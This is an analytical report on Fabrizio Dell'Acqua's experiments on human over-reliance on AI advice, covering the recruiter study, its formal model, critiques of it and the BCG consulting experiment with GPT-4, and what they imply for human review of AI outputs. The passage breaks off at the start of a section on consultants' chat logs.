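# Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's research on over-reliance and what it implies for human oversight of AI

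## What is over-reliance, and why might a better AI make people check less?

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua is a management researcher who runs experiments on what happens to people's work when a capable AI helps them with it. He studied economics at Bocconi University and London Business School, then took a doctorate in management at Columbia University in 2022 with a thesis of three experiments, *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*. As of June 2026 he is a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard Business School and its AI Institute. Four experiments matter most here:

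- With Bruce Kogut and Patryk Perkowski, he put an automated player into teams of people playing a Super Mario video game.
- For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), he hired 181 professional recruiters to screen job applications, some with a more accurate AI, some with a less accurate one and some with none.
- With a larger group, he gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic cases to solve with or without GPT-4, as the HBS AI Institute recounts in *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). One of the cases misled the model.
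- Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, had 776 employees of Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI.

In the recruiter study, Dell'Acqua argues that a better AI can lead people to check less and decide worse. The study is the only one of the four that has not appeared in a journal, and *The Cybernetic Teammate* still lists it as a working paper.

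### Two ways to misuse advice

An AI's advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept it or reject it. Two of the four combinations are mistakes.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI is right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance (rate f) |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance (rate 1 − h) | Error caught (rate h) |

The catch rate, h, is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the person corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of its correct outputs that the person overrules. Calibrated reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, as far as the person can tell them apart.

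The definition of over-reliance needs that proviso too: it is accepting a wrong output when the person could have found out that it was wrong. A doctor who accepts a wrong reading of a scan has not relied on the machine too much if nothing in the scan or the patient's file could have shown the error. Experimenters usually drop this condition, since accepted errors are easier to count than avoidable ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance simply as accepting incorrect advice. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word because they think it misdescribes errors that have several different causes, and so leads organisations towards training and new procedures that address only some of them.

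How often people follow an AI is a poor measure of either mistake. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) works through a case in which people follow the AI exactly as often as it is right. The share of final decisions that are correct can still be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which outputs they overrule. Few experimenters have measured the two mistakes separately. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies among 729 search results that did so with objective metrics, and 20 of those used novices.

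The metrics also differ in which cases they include. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures how often users switched to a wrong answer or rejected a right one, but only when their first answer differed from the AI's. These rates are close to 1 − h and f, but they omit every case where the person would have made the AI's mistake unaided.

### Where the concepts come from

*Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, traces the idea that over-reliance leads to pilot "complacency" to work by Wiener in 1981. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that usually works, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first empirical evidence that it harms performance. In their study, people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the automation was, but became complacent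 when they had other work to do at the same time.

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than the evidence warrants. In the classic test, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who flew without it did better. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the aid raised no alert, from errors of commission, where a person acts on bad advice. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central role, and finds both in experts as well as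 beginners.

People can also make the opposite mistake and rely on algorithms too little. Meehl in 1954 and Dawes in 1979 wrote that simple statistical rules outperform human judgment and that people distrust them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this distrust algorithm aversion in 2015, when they showed that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err. Both over-reliance and distrust carry over to present systems. In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) collect studies in which programmers skim AI-written code instead of reading it properly, and argue that human-factors researchers described the same pattern decades earlier.

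### When does a reviewer add accuracy?

Many proposals for safe AI put a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve what the AI proposes. Whether this helps depends on how often the person accepts the AI's wrong answers and how often they reject its right ones. The effect is simple to calculate for yes-or-no decisions.

Let A be the AI's own accuracy. In a share A of cases the AI is right, and the person leaves a fraction 1 − f of those alone. In the remaining 1 − A the AI is wrong, and the person corrects a fraction h. So

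joint accuracy = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)h.

The reviewer improves on the AI only if this exceeds A, which means that (1 − A)h must exceed Af. Rearranged, the condition is

h/f > A/(1 − A).

The right-hand side is the ratio of the AI's right answers to its wrong ones. It is 3 for an AI that is right 75% of the time, 5.7 at 85%, and 99 at 99%. A reviewer who wrongly overrules 5% of correct outputs must catch more than 15% of the 75% AI's errors to do more good than harm, and just over 28% of the 85% AI's. With the 99% AI, no catch rate is high enough. Even if she cuts her false overrides to 1%, she has to catch more than 99% of the errors. The same rate of false overrides does more harm with a better AI because there are more correct outputs to spoil.

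The formula overstates the reviewer's contribution when there are more than two possible answers, because rejecting a wrong answer then no longer guarantees choosing the right one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an example from 122 items on which the AI had low confidence. People who saw its suggestions adopted them 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion were themselves correct only 28.9% of the time. For such tasks, h has to count only the errors reviewers correct, not all the errors they notice.

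### The 2022 model

So far A, f and h are three separate numbers. Dell'Acqua argues that they are linked, and that h falls when A rises because the person chooses how hard to look. Athey, Bryan and Gans had suggested in 2020 that AI quality and human effort may be substitutes. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* turns that suggestion into a small formal model.

A job candidate is either good (q = 1) or bad (q = 0), and is good with prior probability p. The AI sends a signal s between 0 and 1. The signal has density a·s^(a−1) for good candidates, so it tends to be closer to 1, and density a·(1−s)^(a−1) for bad candidates, so it tends to be closer to 0. The parameter a is the AI's precision. At a = 1 both densities are flat and the signal carries no information. As a grows without limit, the signal reveals whether the candidate is good or bad.

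The recruiter sees s and updates by Bayes' rule. Her probability that the candidate is good becomes

P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)].

She can now choose the likelier answer, which is right with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. Or she can investigate the candidate herself at a cost C, between 0 and 1/2, where a correct decision is worth 1. Investigating always yields the right answer, so its payoff is 1 − C. She therefore investigates only when P lies between C and 1 − C, and otherwise follows the AI.

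A more precise AI pushes P towards 0 or 1 for any given signal. This makes the unchecked decisions better informed, and it also moves more cases out of the zone where she bothers to check. Dell'Acqua's Theorem 1 says that the loss can outweigh the gain. The proof compares the extremes. With a useless AI she checks everything and is always right. With a perfect AI she checks nothing and is always right. Anywhere in between she leaves some cases unchecked and gets some of those wrong, so joint accuracy must fall before it rises. (The proof as printed has a slip: where P is below C it puts the accuracy of an unchecked decision at P, when a recruiter who rejects such a candidate is right with probability 1 − P. The conclusion survives the correction.)

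Dell'Acqua gives no numerical example, so the one below applies his formulas to values chosen for this report, p = 1/2 and C = 0.1.

| Precision a | AI alone | Cases checked | Catch rate h | Joint accuracy | Accuracy minus effort cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 96% | 99.0% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 87.5% | 98.4% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 10% | 79% | 99.3% | 0.98 |

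At a = 2, the posterior P equals the signal s, and signals are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The recruiter checks whenever s is between 0.1 and 0.9, which is 80% of cases. In the other 20% she is wrong 5% of the time on average, so she makes errors in 1% of all cases. At a = 3, P drops to 0.1 when s is 0.25, so she checks only when s is between 0.25 and 0.75, which is 41% of cases. She gets 2.6% of the other 59% wrong, which is 1.6% of all cases. The AI's own errors have halved, but the share of them that she misses has risen from 4% to 12.5%.

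### What the result depends on

The dip in the table is shallow. With C = 0.1, joint accuracy never falls below 98.4% and always stays well above that of the AI alone. A better AI also doesn't always lower joint accuracy in the model. With C = 0.3, the move from a = 2 to a = 3 raises it from 91.0% to 93.8%, because the recruiter was already skipping most of the checking. The theorem shows that a better AI can lower joint accuracy, but it takes data to find out how large the drop is and whether a particular improvement in AI would cause one.

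The prior also matters. With p = 1/2, a person without AI has a strong reason to check. Suppose instead that 98% of cases are fine, which is closer to the situation of someone supervising a system that rarely misbehaves. At C = 0.1, that person checks nothing without AI and is right 98% of the time. With the a = 2 signal, she checks about 3% of cases, the suspicious ones, and her accuracy rises to 98.6%. Here the AI works as an alarm, so she checks more with it than without it.

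The model also assumes that the recruiter can see how strong the signal is in each case. If the AI instead gave her only a verdict and she knew only its overall accuracy, then at C = 0.1 and even odds she would check every case while the AI was less than 90% accurate, and none once it passed 90%. Joint accuracy would drop from 100% to 90% at that point. So an AI that accurately reports its confidence in each case can prevent most of the loss, provided people use Bayes' rule to interpret it.

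The most important assumption is that checking always gives the right answer. A recruiter who investigates therefore never overrules correct advice, so f is zero by construction and under-reliance cannot occur in the model. Theorem 2, which says that algorithm aversion improves joint decisions, depends entirely on this assumption. A person who underrates the AI finds its signals less convincing, so she checks more often, and she is always right when she does. Dell'Acqua notes that the assumption excludes cases where the AI is more accurate than an overconfident human. The theorem fails if checking can give the wrong answer. For example, if checking is right only 80% of the time, a recruiter who distrusts the a = 3 AI enough to follow her own investigation in every case is right 80% of the time, but she would have been right 87.5% of the time if she had always accepted the AI's advice. Dell'Acqua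 argues that Theorem 1 would still hold under a more realistic model of effort, with a J-shaped curve instead of a U-shaped one. That is plausible, but the curve would then combine errors from accepting wrong advice with errors from overruling correct advice, and recruiters in his experiment did sometimes overrule an AI that was always right.

The last column of the table shows that the recruiter is better off with every improvement in the AI. Between a = 2 and a = 3 she gives up about half a percentage point of accuracy and saves half her effort, and her net payoff rises from 0.91 to 0.94. In this model, "falling asleep at the wheel" is a sensible use of her time. It becomes a problem when her errors harm somebody else. An employer or a member of the public who cares about accuracy and has no stake in her effort prefers the worse AI (a = 2). Somebody who gives her effort as much weight as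 she does prefers it only if an error matters to them more than seven times as much as it does to her. That seems doubtful for a missed interview, but it is easy to believe for an error in flying a plane or running a power station.

In the model, raising the recruiter's stake in being right is an alternative to using a worse AI. Doubling the stake halves C to 0.05. With the a = 3 AI, she then checks 53% of cases and joint accuracy reaches 99.4%, compared with 99.0% with the weaker AI at the old stake. Dell'Acqua suggests stronger incentives and more engaging tasks, and the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* stresses that he does not recommend that organisations simply deploy worse models.

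Whether incentives would work that well depends on whether people skip checks by choice, and the cockpit studies give some reason to doubt that they do. The finding that people monitor well when they have nothing else to do fits the model, because monitoring then takes no attention away from other work. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that practice does not cure complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which is odd if people are weighing the effort of checking against its benefits and need only a reason to look harder. A recruiter who has decided that checking is not worthwhile will respond to a bonus, but one who wrongly believes she is already checking may never notice that the bonus applies to her.

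## Did recruiters decide worse with a better AI?

To test his model, Dell'Acqua hired his 181 recruiters through an online freelancing platform at their usual rates, which averaged $40.25 an hour. He gave each of them 44 applications for a software engineering job and asked them to decide whom to interview based only on applicants' mathematical ability. They could invite as many applicants as they liked, and they rated their confidence in each decision on a five-point scale.

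The applicants' details came from an OECD survey of adult skills that had also tested their maths. This let Dell'Acqua mark every decision right or wrong, which is rarely possible in research on hiring.

He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups of 45 or 46. The first had no AI, the second had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, the third had one that was right about 85% of the time, and the fourth had a "perfect" AI that passed on the true answer. The 75% and 85% AIs came from an earlier experiment in which some 400 software engineers wrote programs to predict maths ability from the same survey. The 85% AI was the best of those programs, and the 75% AI combined two middling ones. Recruiters with an AI were told how often it was right, and for the perfect AI the stated figure was more than 99%.

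The first 12 applications were practice. Recruiters did four without AI and eight with whatever AI they had, and learned after each one whether they had decided correctly. The other 32 were scored, and recruiters got no feedback on them. A bonus of up to $20 depended on accuracy. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left 162 recruiters and 5,184 scored decisions. He reports that including the 19 gives consistent results.

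### The results

Dell'Acqua reports each AI's effect as a difference from the group without AI, adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics. The table adds those differences to that group's averages.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted accuracy (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Advice followed | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
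| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

The headline finding comes from comparing the two middle columns. According to the abstract, recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. The gap in correct decisions is one percentage point. If the two AIs had the same effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p = 0.52). The estimate is imprecise because only 81 recruiters had one of these two AIs. The 95% confidence interval implied by the p-value runs from roughly two points in favour of the 85% AI to four points in favour of the 75% AI.

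Recruiters with the 75% AI did 3.1 points better than recruiters without AI, which was statistically significant. Those with the 85% AI did 2.1 points better, which was not. That one effect was significant and the other wasn't is no evidence that the two effects differ from each other.

The claim therefore rests on the confidence-weighted scale, which runs from 1 (always wrong and extremely confident) to 10 (always right and extremely confident). Users of the 75% AI scored 0.21 higher on this scale, with a p-value of 0.06, or 0.05 with further controls. Dell'Acqua calls this difference significant, which is generous because the result is on the edge of the usual threshold and the other main measure shows no clear difference.

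The lead also may not have much to do with better decisions. Getting one more decision in a hundred right can raise the average score by at most 0.09, so more than half of the lead must come from the confidence ratings. The 75% AI's users were surer when they were right, or less sure when they were wrong. An employer who reads the ratings might find that useful, but most people would not take "less accurate" to mean a difference in confidence ratings.

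### Were the recruiters asleep?

The result for time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI or no AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). They didn't open significantly more sections of the applications, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking about the same information.

But this is odd evidence for falling asleep at the wheel. When a candidate is equally likely to be good or bad, the model predicts that people check most with no AI and less as the AI improves. In the experiment, the 75% AI made recruiters spend 50% longer than those with no AI, while the 85% AI left the time they spent about the same.

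Recruiters with the perfect AI fit the model even less well. They knew their AI was right more than 99% of the time. A recruiter who weighed effort against accuracy would have stopped reading the applications, but they still spent 19 seconds on each one and clicked as often as the other recruiters. They overruled the AI 15% of the time and were wrong whenever they did.

Three further claims in the study are weaker than they look.

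According to the abstract, recruiters with the 75% AI learned to work with it and improved, but so did recruiters with the 85% AI and those without AI. Between the first and second halves of the scored applications, correct decisions rose by about 2.9 points without AI, 2.7 points with the 75% AI and 3.5 points with the 85% AI. Dell'Acqua describes the differences between the halves as minimal when he discusses the tables.

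He also reports that the results came mainly from experienced recruiters. The 75% AI raised correct decisions by 3.1 points among those who said they had considerable recruiting experience and by 0.4 points among the rest, while the perfect AI raised them by 10.9 and 16.8 points, respectively. This would make sense if experienced recruiters are more willing to overrule an AI whether or not it is right. But the less experienced group has only 49 recruiters spread over four conditions, and the standard errors are too large to distinguish either difference between the groups from chance. The recruiters also rated their own experience after finishing the task, so working with a good or bad AI could have affected their answers.

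Dell'Acqua's last claim is causal, using an instrumental-variable regression to argue that following the 85% AI more often lowered performance. People were randomly assigned to one AI or the other, which changed how often they followed advice, and the method attributes any resulting change in accuracy to that difference. In effect, it divides the accuracy gap between the two groups by the gap in how often they followed advice. For correct decisions, the estimate is −0.041 with a standard error of 0.078, which is indistinguishable from zero. On the confidence-weighted scale, it is −1.079 with a standard error of 0.591, significant only at the 10% level.

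Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret. The method works only if the assignment affects accuracy solely through how often recruiters follow the advice. Here it also changes how good the advice is, so following the 85% AI isn't the same treatment as following the 75% AI. The conclusion also can't hold in general, because a recruiter who always followed the 85% AI would have been right in 85% of cases.

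### What if they had just obeyed?

Jason Collins (2024) centres his critique in *Human-AI collaboration* on that last point. Recruiters using the 85% AI got 74.4% right, more than ten points below what they would have scored by accepting all its recommendations. Those using the 75% AI scored almost exactly what it would have scored alone. Collins concludes that the recruiters, if anything, relied on the AI too little, and that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert.

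The study doesn't report confidence ratings for the AI alone, so he can't say for certain whether it would also have scored highest on the confidence-weighted scale, though he would be surprised if it didn't. The result depends on the ratings assigned to it. If every recommendation from the 85% AI were rated "very confident", it would score 7.95, well above both groups of users. If every one were rated "confident", it would score 7.25, below the 75% AI's users.

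Collins is right that this is a common pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect and combine experiments from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found the same thing.

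Collins also has doubts about the treatment. The two groups' instructions differed in several ways besides the percentage, so it is impossible to tell which difference mattered. For example, the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect, since people tend not to react differently to numbers in that range. If so, an employer might be able to keep the better AI and describe it less favorably. He would like to see a replication that mixes the wordings, and expects that the difference in accuracy would disappear but the difference in time might remain.

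The evidence on whether people respond to stated accuracy is mixed. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) supports his hunch: three groups received identical advice with different claims about its accuracy, and they used it in much the same way. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) ran larger randomised experiments and found that a model's stated accuracy does affect how much laypeople trust it. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) cites earlier work that may reconcile the two. That work found that telling people a system is accurate increases their reliance on it up to a point, but has less effect than letting them see it be right.

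Dell'Acqua's recruiters watched the AI on only eight applications. On average, the 75% AI would have made two mistakes in that time and the 85% AI just over one, which gave recruiters little evidence for telling them apart. They must still have noticed some difference, because they followed the 85% AI 21 percentage points more often than the 75% AI. A more accurate AI agrees more often with a reasonably accurate recruiter even if the recruiter ignores it, but that would account for only about five of those points.

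### How many errors did they catch?

Collins's comparison gives the net result of the recruiters' interventions but doesn't separate the errors they caught from the correct advice they overrode. Dell'Acqua doesn't report these separately either, but his tables have enough data for a rough estimate using the joint-accuracy formula from the previous section.

With catch rate h and false override rate f, that formula puts correct decisions at A(1 − f) + (1 − A)h. Recruiters follow the AI when they accept its correct advice or miss its errors, so

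advice followed = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)(1 − h).

Subtracting this from the share of correct decisions leaves (1 − A)(2h − 1). For the 85% AI, the difference between correct decisions and advice followed is 0.744 − 0.739 = 0.005. Setting this equal to 0.15(2h − 1) gives h = 0.52, and putting that back into the joint-accuracy formula gives f = 0.22. The same calculation for the 75% AI gives h = 0.95 and f = 0.31. For every 100 applications, that means:

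| | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct advice accepted | 52 | 67 | 85 |
| Correct advice overruled | 23 | 18 | 15 |
| AI errors caught | 24 | 8 | 0 |
| AI errors accepted | 1 | 7 | 0 |

If the middle column is right, the 85% AI's users caught about half of its errors. They made 7 mistakes by accepting bad advice and 18 by rejecting good advice, so under-reliance caused more than twice as many mistakes as over-reliance. To improve on an 85% AI, a reviewer needs a catch rate at least 5.7 times her false override rate. These users' catch rate was 2.4 times their false override rate.

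The column for the 75% AI is hard to believe. Recruiters who were right 72% of the time on their own would have to be right in 95% of the cases where the AI was wrong, but in only 69% of the cases where it was right. One would expect them to do worse where the AI was wrong, since their instructions said that its mistakes were on close calls. In other experiments, people caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes. In one condition of *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, participants overrode 29.1% of the AI's wrong recommendations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also used an AI that was right 75% of the time, and overriding it was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one. In the table above, overrides introduce and fix errors about equally often.

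The problem comes from the 53% follow rate. Recruiters who never looked at the advice would still have agreed with a 75% accurate AI about 61% of the time, provided their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. A rate of 53% would mean they disagreed with the AI more often than if they had ignored it. The AI may have been less accurate on the 32 scored applications than on all 44, but even an accuracy of 70% would imply a catch rate of 87%. The follow rate may also contain an error, though it passes one check. With a perfect AI, following the advice is the same as being correct, and the two figures for that group nearly match, at 84.9% and 84.8%.

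Since the follow rate is suspect in one group, the estimates for the 85% AI also deserve some caution. An error of one point in its follow rate would shift the catch rate by about three points. But regardless of the follow rate, the 85% AI's users must have overruled at least 12.5% of its correct advice to end up at 74.4%, even if they caught none of its errors.

There was a good deal of over-reliance in the experiment, since recruiters accepted perhaps half of the 85% AI's errors. It is less clear that they could have found those errors by looking harder. Compared with recruiters using the 85% AI, those using the 75% AI spent 50% longer on each application but made about one more correct decision per hundred.

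### Why attention may be worth more elsewhere

A good reply to Collins is that this task gave people very little to contribute. The recruiters saw a few facts about strangers, taken from the same survey the engineers had used to build the AIs. No recruiter could telephone a referee or recognise a demanding maths course that was missing from the AI's training data. Dell'Acqua writes that the tension between AI quality and human effort matters most where workers have private information that machines lack or use less well. In such jobs, when a person stops paying attention, that information is left out of the decision, so following the AI is no longer a safe alternative.

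This makes the experiment a poor guide to how much harm inattention does in those jobs. The experiment also can't show that recruiters with useful private knowledge would have lost it by relying on a better AI, because it gave recruiters no such knowledge.

In the closest later test, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), members of the public judged whether statements were true with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o. Unlike the model, they could search the web for more information. When the model gave a 50% probability, they were right 62% of the time. When it was confident, they would have done better by simply agreeing with it. The same under-reliance badly hurt the recruiters' performance.

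Agarwal and colleagues found that AI advice reduces effort. Participants who saw the probabilities put in 9% to 11% less effort than those who didn't, depending on the measure, and they took about 40% less time when the model's prediction was certain than when it was highly uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues contrast the 9% to 11% with a reduction of nearly 40% in Dell'Acqua's study, but that is the difference in time between his two imperfect AIs. The equivalent comparison in his study, between the 85% AI and no AI, shows a statistically insignificant difference of 7%.

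More precise advice reduced participants' effort, but not enough to make their decisions worse. Participants were right 68.9% of the time without AI and 72.3% with the model's exact probabilities. Showing them three coarse levels of probability instead made no significant difference (72.5%). Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, the direct benefit of more precise advice outweighs the effort it displaces. This is evidence against a general rule that better AI makes for worse decisions, though it isn't a replication of Dell'Acqua's study, because the people, the task and the form of the advice were all different.

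The recruiter study seems to have no direct replication or later version. Even so, the HBS AI Institute calls its results "clear and striking" in its 2026 account.

### The popular version

Many readers will know the study from *Co-Intelligence*, the 2024 book by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who worked with Dell'Acqua on the consulting experiment. *Why great AI produces lazy humans*, an adapted extract from the book, says, as the book does, that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all".

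Recruiters who used the 85% accurate AI got 74.4% of decisions right and unaided recruiters got 72.3%, so the second half of that claim is wrong. The difference is not statistically significant, but the AI's users also did better on the confidence-weighted scale.

Mollick also writes that these recruiters "blindly followed" the AI and did not improve over time. But they rejected its advice in about a quarter of cases, and their accuracy rose slightly more than that of recruiters using the other imperfect AI. He also says they became less skilled in their own judgment, but the experiment didn't measure this, because Dell'Acqua never tested the recruiters without AI after they had worked with it.

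## What do the consulting and team experiments add?

The recruiters had little chance of outperforming their AI by looking harder, because the applications contained little that the AI had missed. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) worked with and without GPT-4. The experiment included a problem that the AI answered incorrectly, and participants had the information needed to correct it. The experiment took place in 2023, when GPT-4 was the most capable model available, and *Organization Science* published the paper in March 2026.

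The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly, and it does not match how hard the tasks seem to people. In 2023, language models were good at coming up with ideas, which people find hard, but could fail at basic arithmetic, which people expect any computer to do. AI can also do one step of an assignment well and another badly. Someone who decides whether to trust it by how hard a step looks will therefore sometimes trust it on steps it gets wrong.

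The published abstract defines the frontier slightly differently, by whether AI assistance makes people perform better or worse. That definition guarantees that AI harms the performance of people who use it outside the frontier. If the frontier is instead defined by what the AI itself can do, the harm is a real finding, because people could have ignored or corrected a bad answer.

Each consultant first did a task without AI, as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. About half (385 people) developed a new shoe through 18 small tasks that suited GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Graders rated their answers about 32% higher. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) had reported a gain of more than 40% in the working paper.

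### A case that GPT-4 got wrong

The other 373 consultants had to tell the chief executive of a fictional company which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed how to read it. The researchers adapted the case from one BCG uses in job interviews, and pretested it several times to make sure GPT-4 would give a wrong answer if a consultant simply pasted in the instructions and materials.

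| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus overview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time (minutes) | 37.7 | 30.9 | 26.2 |
| Coherence of the memo (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Access to GPT-4 lowered the share of correct recommendations by 14 percentage points, or by 24.5 points with the overview. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 3 to 24 points and 14 to 35 points, so the harm is clear but its size is uncertain. Still, about 65% of the consultants with GPT-4 chose the right brand.

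The gap between the two AI groups is less certain, with significance only at the 10% level (p = 0.08). The overview may have made things worse, and it is very unlikely to have helped much with this case. But consultants who had the overview finished 30% sooner than those without AI, compared with 18% for those who had GPT-4 alone, and that difference is significant.

Consultants who made an honest effort received recognition that counted towards their annual bonus, unless they were in the bottom 5% of performers, and supervisors heard about the top 20%. These incentives to do well did not prevent the loss, but every group had them, so the experiment can't show whether the loss would have been larger without them. The incentives rewarded quality, not speed, but consultants could move on as soon as they finished the case, so someone who checked less kept the time she saved, as in Dell'Acqua's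 model.

### How much can one case show?

The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would fail at it. The result therefore shows that AI can make skilled people do worse at their own kind of work, but not how often this happens. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the use of a single such task "an inherent limitation". Their preregistration, the plan they filed in advance, did not include the idea of a jagged frontier or a detailed description of the tasks.

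A test made up only of the AI's failures can also make a sensible habit look foolish. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of tasks, its user can't tell which ones it will get wrong, and checking an answer takes effort equal to a tenth of the value of a correct answer. Checking 100 answers would gain her five more correct answers on average, but the effort would equal the value of ten, so she does better by not checking. She will be right 95% of the time, but an experimenter who gives her only a task from the other 5% will record a catch rate of zero.

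This doesn't excuse the consultants, since nobody knows what share of their work would have been beyond GPT-4's abilities, and the harm from a wrong recommendation to a chief executive could far outweigh the half hour needed to check it. But it does mean that the 19-point average loss doesn't measure the overall effect of giving consultants AI.

The brand case also gave consultants little chance to overrule correct advice, the mistake that hurt the recruiters most, because GPT-4 would normally recommend the wrong brand. A consultant who distrusted everything it produced would have been no less accurate. The case can therefore reveal over-reliance but hardly any under-reliance, so it can't show which is the bigger problem in consulting.

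### Was over-reliance the cause?

The consulting experiment gives better evidence than the recruiter experiment that participants could have found the error. Without AI, 84.5% of similar consultants solved the case from the same materials. Consultants were assigned to groups at random, so around 19 in every 100 of those with GPT-4 must have got the case wrong because they had it.

If GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand to everyone, its own accuracy in this case was zero, and joint accuracy equals the share of its errors that consultants caught. That share would be 71% with GPT-4 alone and 60% with the overview. These figures are probably too high, because some consultants may have guided GPT-4 to the right answer.

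The article infers over-reliance from the results rather than measuring it directly. It doesn't report what GPT-4 recommended to each consultant, or how many followed the recommendation. It notes that the consultants did worse even though they didn't need the AI's output to complete the task. According to an endnote, 97.6% of those given GPT-4 used it at least once. The HBS AI Institute is less cautious and calls over-reliance "the mechanism of failure".

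Consultants with AI may have finished sooner because they spent less time on the interview notes, or because GPT-4 helped them write the memo faster. We therefore can't tell from the time savings alone whether they read the notes less carefully.

A consultant could reach the same wrong answer in two ways. She might paste in the files without reading the notes properly, or she might read them, suspect a problem, and then dismiss her suspicion because she finds GPT-4's analysis convincing. Only the first is what Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel."

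Dell'Acqua and colleagues also suggest that such losses can arise when AI does exceptionally well on neighbouring tasks. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. No consultant did both the shoe tasks and the brand case, so none started the case having just seen GPT-4 succeed at the shoe tasks. The consultants could still have been impressed by its writing within the case, or by using it before the experiment.

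### Better-written wrong answers

The memos raise a separate problem for anyone who reviews work done with AI. BCG consultants and business students graded each memo for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence without knowing which brand was correct. Memos written with GPT-4 scored 18% higher than those written without it, and memos written with both GPT-4 and the overview scored 25% higher.

The gain held for wrong answers too. The next table adds the article's adjusted effects to the averages for the group without AI.

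| Estimated coherence (1–10) | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 plus overview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct recommendation | 6.0 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Wrong recommendation | 5.3 | 7.1 | 6.8 |

By this estimate, a wrong memo written with GPT-4 read better than a right one written without it. Polish would have been a less reliable sign of careful thinking, and a supervisor who relied on it might have been misled if only some of her staff used AI.

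The estimates are rough because only 20 people without AI got the case wrong. They also don't isolate the effect of AI on any particular person's writing, because the wrong answers in the AI groups include some from able consultants who would have solved the case without AI and who perhaps write better memos anyway.

Even without AI, polish was a weak sign that a memo was right. Scores for right and wrong memos differed by about 0.6 points, while scores within the no-AI group had a standard deviation of 2.2. A supervisor already had to look at the evidence behind a recommendation to know whether it was sound.

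### What the chat logs show

BCG's platform recorded every prompt and reply, which allowed some of the same researchers to study how the consultants had used GPT-4. In *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* (2025), Randazzo and colleagues sort the 244 consultants who had it for the brand case into three styles. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, summarise the results:

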